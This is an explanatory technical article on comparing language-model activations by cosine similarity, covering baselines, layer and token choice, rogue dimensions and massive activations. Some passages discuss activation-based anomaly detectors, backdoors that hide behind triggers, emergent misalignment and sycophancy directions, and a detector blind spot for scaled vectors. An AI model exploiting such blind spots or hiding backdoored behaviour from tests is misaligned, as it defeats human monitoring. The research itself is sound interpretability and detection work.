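# Using cosine similarity of activations to compare inputs and detect anomalous model behaviour

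## Activations, cosine similarity and what the measure is used for

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors (lists of numbers of equal length) point in the same direction. It ranges from −1 to 1. Neural network researchers apply it to activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They use it to group inputs, to detect when a model's internal state is unusual, and to argue that two behaviours of a model come from the same internal mechanism. Most of the evidence comes from language models with public weights, because computing the measure requires access to a model's internals.

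### How text becomes vectors

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, an early and small language model, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, depending on the variant. The model then uses a table to replace each token with a vector, called its embedding. At this stage the vector doesn't depend on context, so the word "bank" gets the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

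Context comes in through the layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two blocks that both work by addition. An attention block computes a weighted mix of information from the token's own vector and those of earlier tokens, and adds the result to the token's vector. A feed-forward block then passes that one vector through a small network and adds the output. With x for the vector that enters the layer, m for the vector between the blocks and y for the vector that leaves:

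m = x + Attention(x and the vectors before it)

y = m + FeedForward(m)

Each block only adds to the vector, so the vector keeps the same number of coordinates at every layer. It acts as a running total, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token or, after some selection or averaging, for one input. It is usually taken from the residual stream after a given layer, but it can also be the output of a single block. The number of coordinates, d, is the model's width, which is 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B, according to tables in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025). In a 32-layer model of width 4,096, a 20-token prompt produces 640 activation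 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector has access to the whole input. For this reason, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats the last position as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the whole input.

### The cosine formula

For two vectors a and b with d coordinates each,

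cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d·b_d) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Perpendicular vectors have cosine 0 and opposite vectors −1. The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.3 means a share of only 9 per cent.

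Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors. If (3, 4) is replaced with (30, 40), its cosine similarity with (4, 3) is still 0.96. For activations, this removes differences in scale that may mean nothing, but a detector that uses only cosine similarity will also miss an input whose activation vector points in the usual direction but is ten times longer than usual.

Cosine is closely related to ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If a and b both have length one, then

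‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

In the example, scaling to length one gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2(1 − 0.96). When all vectors have length one, ranking neighbours by cosine therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Euclidean distance. Cosine distance, defined as one minus the cosine, is half the squared distance. It is not a distance in the strict sense because it can violate the triangle inequality. For directions in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has a cosine distance of about 0.29, so the two steps total about 0.59, while the cosine distance from 0 to 90 degrees is 1. Algorithms that rely on the triangle inequality need the angle or the Euclidean distance between the scaled vectors.

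Cosine similarity is also related to Pearson correlation, the usual statistical measure of whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Correlation is the cosine after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own coordinates, so the two are equal when those means are already zero. Otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, but subtracting 3.5 from every coordinate gives (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so their correlation is −1. Many transformers contain a step called layer normalisation, which subtracts exactly this mean, but Ferrando and colleagues point out that Llama 2 and other recent models use a variant that omits the subtraction. Centring is a different operation that subtracts the average activation vector of many inputs, which removes what those inputs have in common rather than what the coordinates of a single vector have in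 common.

Cosine similarity is older than neural language models. From the 1960s, Gerard Salton and others working on text retrieval represented each document by how often each word occurs in it, and ranked documents by the cosine between their word counts and the query's. Cosine appealed to them because it ignores length, so a long article and a short note on the same subject score alike. Word counts are never negative, so these cosines run from 0 to 1. Researchers later used cosine to compare word vectors, which a model learns from text. Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) list this in *Toy Models of Superposition* among the findings that led them to think of a network's features, the properties of an input that it represents,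 as directions in the space of activations. If they are roughly right, it makes sense to measure the angle between activations.

### What unrelated directions score

Interpreting a cosine of 0.1 requires knowing what cosine to expect from two unrelated vectors. Random directions form a wide range of angles in two or three dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why, step by step. Let u and v be independent random vectors of length one in d dimensions. We can rotate the coordinates so that u is (1, 0, …, 0). Rotation changes neither the angle between the vectors nor the distribution of v, so the cosine is now v₁, the first coordinate of v. This is distributed symmetrically around 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of the d coordinates of v sum to 1 and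 all have the same average, so the average of v₁² is 1/d and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d. For d = 384, the width in that paper, the standard deviation is 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees either side of a right angle.

For large d the distribution is close to normal, so about 99.7 per cent of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero. The widths below are from Luisto.

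| Width d | Model | 1/√d | Three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 small | 0.036 | 0.108 |
| 4,096 | LLaMA-2 7B | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| 5,120 | LLaMA-2 13B | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| 8,192 | LLaMA-2 70B | 0.011 | 0.033 |

A space of d dimensions holds only d directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that are almost perpendicular can grow exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks use these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The stored features interfere with each other. If two features have directions with a cosine of 0.05, fully activating one makes the other look 5 per cent active. This interference is low when few features are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that superposition appeared as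 the features became sparser, but they say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

People can also easily overstate how many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space of realistic width. For a tolerance of 0.1 on the cosine, Luisto calculates that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the theorem usually cited here, guarantees more than the trivial d directions only when the width d is at least about 30,000. He estimates from simulations that the achievable number at width 768 is somewhere between a thousand and a hundred thousand, which is more than the lemma guarantees.

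*Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) argues that, for its word vectors, cosine similarity measures the fraction of features two vectors share. Suppose each vector is the sum of k nearly perpendicular feature directions of length one, and the two vectors share m of them. The shared features contribute m to the dot product and the rest contribute roughly nothing. Both vectors have length about √k, so their cosine is about m/k. This interpretation depends on the features having similar strength. If two vectors each have ten unshared features of strength 1 and they share one feature of strength 10, their cosine is 100/110, or about 0.91, although they share only one of their eleven features.

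Real activations are not random directions, so a cosine far above 1/√d may not reflect anything specific to the two inputs. Luisto measured an average cosine of 0.27 between GPT-2's token embeddings, even before the first layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B add to the residual stream and found cosines averaging about −0.2. For random directions at the model's width, any cosine below −0.1 is at least a six-sigma event. Against a baseline of vectors drawn independently from the layers' actual outputs, a typical case was only about three sigma.

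### Directions for behaviours, and ways to test them

The vectors being compared can also be computed from many inputs. A difference-of-means direction is the average activation with some behaviour minus the average without it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, computed one for truth by subtracting a model's average activation over false statements from its average over true ones. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used matched pairs in which the same multiple-choice question ended once in the answer letter that shows a behaviour such as sycophancy and once in the letter that shows its opposite. Matching matters because any average difference between the two groups becomes part of the direction. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) built such a direction from 50 pairs of responses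 in models with emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. It warns that the direction may also encode differences in content or style, and does not treat it as a direct measure of misalignment.

Two interventions test whether a direction does anything. Steering adds it to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes it. For a direction r of length one and an activation vector x, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) writes these as

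steering: x → x + αr

ablation: x → x − (x·r) r

where α sets the strength. After ablation the cosine between x and r is exactly zero. (Researchers also speak of ablating a single coordinate, which is the case where r points along one axis.) When Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B with a sycophancy direction at layer 13, the model praised a user's plan to eat nothing but dessert; with the sign reversed, it called dessert an unhealthy choice.

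The random baseline also helps interpret a small cosine between two directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a cosine of 0.04 between the difference-of-means direction for misalignment and the direction that fine-tuning wrote into the model's weights. At width 5,120, this is about 2.9 standard deviations above zero, so the paper uses "near-orthogonal" as a description, not as the result of a test.

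A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model can behave normally in every test that omits the trigger. Backdoors are convenient for experiments on anomaly detection because whoever planted one knows which inputs a detector should flag. The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one. For example, three anomalous and four normal inputs form twelve pairs of one anomalous and one normal input, and a detector that ranks nine of those pairs correctly has an AUROC of 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

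### The three uses and what each assumes

Grouping inputs by cosine similarity assumes that inputs which a model handles alike produce activations pointing the same way, and that the similarity comes from the property of interest. But it may come from something else. In the multiple-choice data of Panickssery and colleagues, activations always separated by whether the answer letter was A or B, whatever behaviour was being studied. Anomaly detection starts from a reference set of inputs on which people trust the model to behave normally, and raises an alarm when a new activation vector points too far away from that set. This assumes that normal inputs keep to a limited range of directions and that unusual behaviour turns the vector out of that range. That second assumption fails if the behaviour changes only the vector's length or a component too small to move the angle. To test for a shared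 mechanism, researchers compare the directions of two behaviours, or of one behaviour in two models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reviews 2025 results from Soligo and colleagues, who found cosines above 0.8 between the difference-of-means directions of misaligned models in all but four layers. Inferring a common mechanism from such a number also requires assuming that the same parts of the network produce and use both directions. A high cosine does not establish this, because two directions will also agree if the data behind them share a topic or tone.

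## Choosing which activations to compare

One run of a model produces hundreds or thousands of activation vectors, so before comparing two runs, a researcher has to pick one vector from each run or combine many from each run into one. The same two texts can have a cosine similarity of 0.1 under one choice and 0.9 under another.

### Layer

Vectors from the first few layers mostly reflect the token itself and its neighbours. Vectors from the last few closely reflect the scores for the next token, so two unrelated prompts that both call for the answer "Yes" may have similar vectors there. Researchers interested in the subject of a text, or in how a model will handle it, therefore tend to use the middle layers.

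Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much depth matters in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. At ten depths in each model they looked for the direction that best separates true from false answers, positive from negative reviews, and questions the model can answer from questions it cannot. For truth and sentiment they also steered with the difference-of-means direction at the same layer. Some of their results for truth in Llama, with its 32 layers counted from 0:

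| Layer | AUROC, true against false answers | Shift towards true answers under steering (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.309 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 |

The AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for any model and task across layers from three-eighths of the depth upward. Early layers did worse, most of all on the answerable questions in Gemma, where layer 6 reached 0.650 and layer 24 reached 0.937. At layer 28 the truth direction still separates the answers well, but the steering column shows that adding it there has almost no effect. The steering strength differed between layers, so the rows are not strictly comparable. However, weak steering is unlikely to explain the result, because steering at layer 28 disturbed unrelated text more than steering at layer 4 did. A late layer may therefore be nearly as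 good as a middle one for sorting inputs, but a claim about what drives the model's behaviour needs a layer where adding the direction has an effect.

These AUROCs measure separation along one fitted direction. Cosine similarity uses all the coordinates, so a layer can have an AUROC of 0.96 and still give almost the same cosine for every pair of inputs.

Layer numbers are also easy to get wrong. The Hugging Face library is the usual software for running open-weight models, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the list of hidden states it returns for Llama and Qwen2. The list starts with the embeddings, so if layers and entries are both counted from 0, the output of layer 14 is entry 15. Only the last entry has been through the model's final normalisation, and this alone may explain a jump in similarity at the end of a layer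 sweep.

### Token

The last prompt token is the common default, since only its vector can draw on the whole prompt and the model predicts the first token of its answer from there. In chat models, however, this token is usually part of the chat template, which wraps the user's text in fixed markers, so the final few tokens before the answer are the same for every prompt. Their vectors then have a large part in common. For example, if the shared part has length 3 and each prompt adds a part of length 1, at right angles to the shared part and to the parts added by other prompts, the cosine between any two prompts is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. All pairs then score high, within a narrow band.

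Reading the last token of the instruction, before the markers, avoids some of this. But that token may be a question mark in one prompt and a surname in another, which lowers the similarity for a trivial reason. Its vector also leaves out whatever the model computes at the markers. Sadeghi and Becker ran their chat models on raw text without a template, which removes the problem, but people don't normally use those models that way.

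Averaging activations over many tokens keeps information that may not be present at any single position, but it dilutes anything that appears at only a few of them. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of turning a passage into one vector, on 17 concepts and three older models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The last token had a mean AUROC of 0.764, the plain average 0.770, and the best rule, a hierarchical average over windows of text, 0.780. The best rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11 on concepts of medium difficulty. The first token scored 0.50, which is chance, because in these models it is a start marker that can attend only to itself. Its vector is therefore the same for every input, and any two texts have a cosine similarity of 1 there. That vector often also has a few extremely large coordinates (massive activations), so an average that includes it can point mostly in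 its direction.

Several concepts, such as causation and hedging, averaged around 0.4, which Agarwal calls near chance. With about 1,400 training passages per concept, 0.4 is well below chance. The negatives for these concepts were rewrites of the positives, so a passage and its rewrite probably sometimes fell on opposite sides of the split between training and test data, and the classifier gave the test passage the label of its counterpart in the training data, which was the wrong one. These low scores reduce the averages for every rule.

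On newer models, Sadeghi and Becker found that averaging lowered the AUROC for truth by 0.007 to 0.016 compared with the last token. It raised the AUROC for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, though none of these gains were significant after correction for multiple tests. They suggest that sentiment is spread over a whole review. Taking the maximum over tokens did worse in all six cases, by up to 0.10, but they had fitted the direction at the last token, which puts the maximum at a disadvantage. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token was best for detecting environmental content and the maximum was best for social and governance content. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) tried the last 5 or 10 tokens in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. This was often as good as the last token on one dataset and generally less stable on another. In most cases,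 the best choice probably depends on where in the text the property appears.

Averaging over more tokens also raises the cosine similarity between texts, which these AUROCs don't show. Suppose every token's vector consists of a shared part of length 1 and an independent part of length 3. Two single tokens have an expected cosine of about 1/10. Averaging over 100 tokens leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the independent part to about 0.3, so the cosine rises to about 1/1.09, or 0.92. Real tokens in one text are not independent, which weakens the effect, but long texts will still look more alike than short ones. Comparisons should therefore average over equal numbers of tokens.

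The order of scoring and averaging also matters. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and then averages the scores. With a linear score, this gives the same result as scoring the average vector, but with cosine similarity it does not. If two texts each consist of the token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average vectors have a cosine of 1, while the cosines of the four possible token pairs, taking one token from each text, average 0.5.

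Activations from prompt tokens can miss behaviour that develops only during generation. A model may begin a sensible answer and drift into harmful advice three paragraphs later, with no sign of this at the last prompt token. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses activations from generated tokens only, and its prompts ask the model to solve the problem, so that the vectors reflect the solution and not just the wording of the question. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the last prompt token for their main experiment but switched to response averages when they appended random tokens to prompts, because the final position would have produced artefacts. However, response vectors also reflect the words of the response, so two refusals will look alike partly because both open with an apology.

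### Component

The residual stream is the safe default because it contains everything added so far and is the input to later layers. But two residual streams can have a high cosine similarity even when the outputs of a single attention or feed-forward block clearly differ. Suppose two inputs reach a block with the same vector of length 1, and the block adds a vector of length 0.3 to each. If the two added vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the original vector, the cosine between the resulting residual streams is 1/1.09, or about 0.92, while the cosine between the block outputs is 0.

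If residual cosines stay above 0.9 even though the model's answers differ, block outputs are worth comparing. They are useful for narrow questions, such as whether attention carries information about a trigger phrase to the last token. They are a poor guide to the state of the model as a whole, because later layers can undo what a block writes. Patrawala and colleagues found negative cosines between the contributions of neighbouring layers, which suggests that this happens often.

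### One layer, several layers, and the change between layers

Joining the vectors of several layers end to end avoids having to choose a layer, but it weights the layers unequally. The cosine of the joined vectors is

cos = Σ ‖a_l‖ ‖b_l‖ cos(a_l, b_l) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a_l and b_l are the vectors at layer l, and a and b the joined ones. If the vectors have length 1 at one layer and 10 at another, with cosines of 0 and 1, the joined cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. Residual vectors usually grow with depth, so late layers dominate unless one first scales each layer's vector to length one.

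Another option is to compare each layer's activations with the next layer's within a single run. These cosines are high because each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector 0.3 times as long as its input, the cosine between input and output is 1/√1.09, or about 0.96. Any sign of an anomaly would therefore be a departure from the usual cosine at that depth. Some backdoor monitors use these layer-to-layer cosines, and the depth at which a backdoor is detectable differs between model families.

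Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested whether these profiles help to detect hallucinations, meaning factually wrong answers, in English and Arabic. They take the residual vector at every second layer and apply a softmax, which exponentiates each coordinate and divides by the total. Then they compute the cosine between consecutive selected layers and average it over the generated tokens. (After a softmax, a coordinate that was larger by 5 has 148 times the weight, so the largest few coordinates largely determine the cosine.) A small neural network receives these cosines together with a second distance between the same layers, similar comparisons of attention patterns, and statistics of the token probabilities. Its AUROCs on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, were:

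| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.573 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.700 | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.439 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.660 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.715 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.664 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.597 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.573 |

The first language in each column is the one used for training. When the training data came from the other language, the average AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.63 for Arabic answers and from 0.72 to 0.58 for English ones. It barely fell for Phi-4-mini, while SILMA's detectors ranked answers worse than chance. Even these figures may be too high, because Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features of each language separately, which requires a batch of answers in the new language. Detectors transferred better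 between two Arabic datasets. Those trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA averaged 0.70 on the second dataset, slightly above the 0.68 for detectors trained on that dataset.

The experiments never test the cosines alone, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from them. Layer-to-layer features as a group did well within one language, but across languages, detectors without them beat the full detector by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Plots of example answers are at best suggestive evidence that the cosines help. In the upper layers of several models, the cosines of true and false answers diverged more consistently than the other distance did.

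### Raw vectors or differences

A raw activation vector reflects topic, format, position and tone as well as the property the researcher wants to study. Subtracting the vector for a second condition removes what the two conditions share. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) look for the training examples responsible for a change in a model's behaviour. They take a prompt that the model answers differently before and after a round of training, run both answers through the earlier model, average the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtract one average from the other. They do the same with the preferred and rejected answers in each training example, and take the cosine between the two differences. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the subtraction removes most of the prompt's contribution.

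As with any difference-of-means direction, unwanted differences between the answers remain. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built difference directions for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B from seven types of prompt, and each type gave a distinct direction. Braun also found that steering works more reliably when the individual differences have higher cosine similarity with their average. Checking this similarity is useful before relying on the average. If the individual differences point in very different directions, the average still has a direction, but it may not mean much.

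Subtracting the same baseline from two activations can make the differences similar even when the activations are unrelated. Let a, b and c be mutually perpendicular vectors of length one. The differences a − b and c − b have a dot product of 1 and a length of √2 each, so their cosine is 0.5, although the cosine of a and c is 0. Two differences should therefore use separate baseline examples, or at least a baseline averaged over enough examples to make its noise small. Averaging does not help if the baseline condition itself is unusual.

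### The best-layer problem

Trying many layers and reporting only the best one inflates the result. Suppose a chance-level detector runs at 40 layers on 50 anomalous and 50 normal inputs. At each layer, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. If the layers were independent, the best AUROC would average about 0.63, which is 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that at least one layer passes a test at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so 40 layers count as far fewer independent attempts. With five independent attempts, the figures would be 0.57 and 23 per cent.

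The remedy is to choose the layer on separate data. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer in advance, at 0.44 of the model's depth, and then checked how much a search would have improved the result. The layer that scored best on one half of the held-out data beat the fixed layer by at most 0.006 on the other half. The inflation from choosing a layer on the test data is small with thousands of examples and a strong signal, but it is larger with a few dozen prompts. Another option is to choose the layer by a criterion other than the result being reported. Agarwal picked each model's layer on training data using the plain average, so that the choice would not favour the winning rule. Xiao and Aranguri chose layer 20 because steering worked best at layers 19 and 20 of the eleven they tried. Without separate data, one can shuffle the labels many times, search all the layers again each time, and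 compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. It also helps to report the results for every layer tested, as Li and colleagues do alongside their best-correlating layers.

### A worked specification

Suppose we want to know whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds in the same way to the prompts "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour's python?"

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
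| Input | Standard chat template, one prompt at a time, no padding |
| Layer | 14 counting from 0 (entry 15 in Hugging Face), fixed before the run |
| Token, first reading | The question mark, the last token of each instruction |
| Token, second reading | Average over the first 50 tokens of the most probable answer |
| Component | Residual stream after the layer |
| Layers combined | None |
| Vector | Raw, with no subtraction; average first, then take the cosine |
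| Baseline | 1,000 pairs of unrelated questions ending in a question mark, read the same way |
| Result to report | Both cosines, each with its rank among the baseline pairs |

If the first cosine ranks near the top of its baseline and the second near the middle, the most likely explanation is that the prompts share wording but the model answers them differently.

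## Correcting for the few dimensions that dominate the score

A layer's anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen activation vectors from that layer. It is often well above zero, and a few coordinates often produce most of it, which makes it fairly easy to correct.

### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

The cosine of u and v is a sum over coordinates, in which coordinate i contributes u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Averaging this term over many random pairs gives the coordinate's contribution to the anisotropy, which is the average cosine between random pairs. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) computed these contributions from 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four early transformers with 12 layers and 768 coordinates each. If all coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13 per cent of the total.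 In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99 per cent or more. They call such coordinates rogue dimensions.

A coordinate with the same large value for every token raises all cosines but barely affects which pairs score higher than others. To test whether the rogue dimensions also affect how pairs compare, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosines, and squared the correlation between the old and new scores. An r² near 1 means that the removal hardly changed how pairs compare, while an r² near 0 means that the removed coordinates had determined almost all the differences between pairs.

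| Model and layer | Anisotropy | Share from largest coordinate | r² after removing 1 | r² after removing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| Word2Vec (no layers) | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

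In XLNet's layer 12, removing one coordinate lowered r² to 0.028. Removing only one may not be enough in other models. In GPT-2's layer 11, three coordinates contribute almost equally to the cosine similarity, and r² stays high until all three are removed.

The few coordinates that dominate the cosine, called rogue dimensions, mattered much less to the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, zeroing rogue dimensions had almost no effect. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Rogue dimensions often mattered more than ordinary ones, but not nearly in proportion to their share of the cosine. Many of them track full stops and the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens in first position have an average cosine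 above 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere.

### A worked example

The largest coordinate in XLNet's last layer averages 180. The other 767 average about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose first that the large coordinate is exactly 180 for every token. For two unrelated tokens it adds 180² = 32,400 to the dot product. The other products are as often negative as positive and roughly cancel, but these coordinates still add 767 × 0.77² ≈ 455 to each squared length. The cosine is therefore about

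32,400 / (32,400 + 455) = 0.986

Subtracting the average activation vector removes the 180 in the dominant coordinate and leaves the other 767 coordinates. The cosine similarity between unrelated tokens then averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√767 ≈ 0.036.

In this simple case the raw cosines still contain useful information. If C is the constant coordinate and a and b are the two vectors without it, then for large C

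cos ≈ 1 − ‖a − b‖² / (2C²)

so the raw cosine ranks pairs by the Euclidean distance between their remaining coordinates. However, the differences are tiny. Scores of unrelated pairs vary by only about 0.0007 around 0.986. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values just below 1 are 0.004 apart, so a cosine rounded to that format would lose these differences entirely. It is safer to convert activations to 32-bit numbers first.

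Real rogue dimensions also vary between tokens. Suppose the large coordinate still averages 180 but has a standard deviation of 30. After centring, two unrelated tokens have a cosine of about 900/(900 + 455) = 0.66 if both lie one standard deviation above the mean, and −0.66 if they lie one standard deviation on opposite sides of it. The average cosine over all pairs is zero, so the anisotropy is gone, but one coordinate still largely determines each score. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation fixes this by giving the large coordinate the same weight as any other.

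### Massive activations in larger models

Larger language models have even more extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median in its layer. In LLaMA-2 7B, the paper reports up to four per text, in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These values appear suddenly at layer 2 and persist until layer 30 of 32, so they are present in all the middle layers that researchers often compare.

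Coordinates that are moderately large for many tokens are a separate phenomenon from massive activations. LLaMA-2 7B has ten of these outlier coordinates by an earlier definition, and none of them is 1415 or 2533. Outlier coordinates distort comparisons between ordinary tokens, while massive activations distort comparisons and averages that include one of the special tokens. For example, if the first token of a 20-token prompt has a vector of length 3,000 and the others have length 25, the first token contributes a vector of length 150 to the average, and the other 19 together contribute at most 24. Two such prompts with nothing in common would still have a cosine of about 0.97 or more.

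Massive activations are also essential to the model, which seems to conflict with the ablation results for XLNet and GPT-2. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of these values to zero at layer 2 of LLaMA-2 7B, average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. When they instead set the values to their average over many texts, accuracy stayed at 69 per cent. The model therefore depends on the values being present, but hardly at all on how they differ between texts. Subtracting them loses little when comparing inputs, even though deleting them from a running model severely harms its performance.

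*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains where the values come from. In this work, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones. In the affected coordinates, such a block in Llama 2 7B computes roughly

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalised vector, s is a direction that all affected coordinates nearly share, and λ_k is a large constant for coordinate k. If a token's vector lines up with s, all of these coordinates spike together, in nearly fixed proportions. Two such tokens will then have a cosine close to 1 whatever the tokens are. The values stay in the residual stream until blocks near the end add the opposite values and cancel them. In Qwen3 8B this lasts from layer 7 to the last two of its 36 layers.

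Recent models differ enormously in how large the values get. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, and 20 of the 24 met the 2024 definition. Some of the peaks, with the median size of the coordinates at the same token:

| Model | Largest value | Median at that token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
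| Qwen2.5 7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,650 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,625 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,318 |

Peaks usually grow with size within a family, but between generations they may rise (Gemma 2 to 3) or collapse (Qwen3 to 3.5). Qwen3.5 9B does not meet the definition, but its cosines may still be unreliable. A coordinate 280 times the typical size adds about 78,000 times as much to the squared length, so it contributes more than several thousand ordinary coordinates combined. Chen and colleagues were interested in compressing models to low-precision numbers and did not measure cosines. Their maxima come from 19.5 million tokens and don't show how many tokens have such values.

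The evidence conflicts on whether massive activations occur at only a few tokens or at all of them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list spikes at only a small number of tokens as a recurring property. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations in every token's vector in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, as in the older Pythia models. The conflict may come from counting different things, since a coordinate can be large at every token and a thousand times larger at the first. Leaving out the tokens that spike is enough if there are only a few, but if all of them spike, the coordinates need correcting. Plotting the largest coordinates by token for the model at hand takes a few minutes and is more reliable than assuming either pattern.

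### The corrections

For a reference sample of activation vectors, let μ be the average vector, σ_i the standard deviation of coordinate i, C the covariance matrix (how each pair of coordinates varies together), and u₁, u₂, … the directions along which the sample varies most.

| Correction | Formula | Reference data | Work per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | x − μ | Hundreds of vectors | d subtractions |
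| Standardising | (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i | Hundreds of vectors | d subtractions and divisions |
| Dropping coordinates | set chosen x_i to 0 | Enough random pairs to find them | Almost none |
| Removing leading directions | x − μ − Σ ((x − μ)·u_k) u_k | Hundreds to thousands | About 2d multiplications per direction |
| Whitening | C^(−1/2) (x − μ) | Many more vectors than d | d² multiplications |
| Rank correlation | correlate the ranks of the coordinates | None | One sort |

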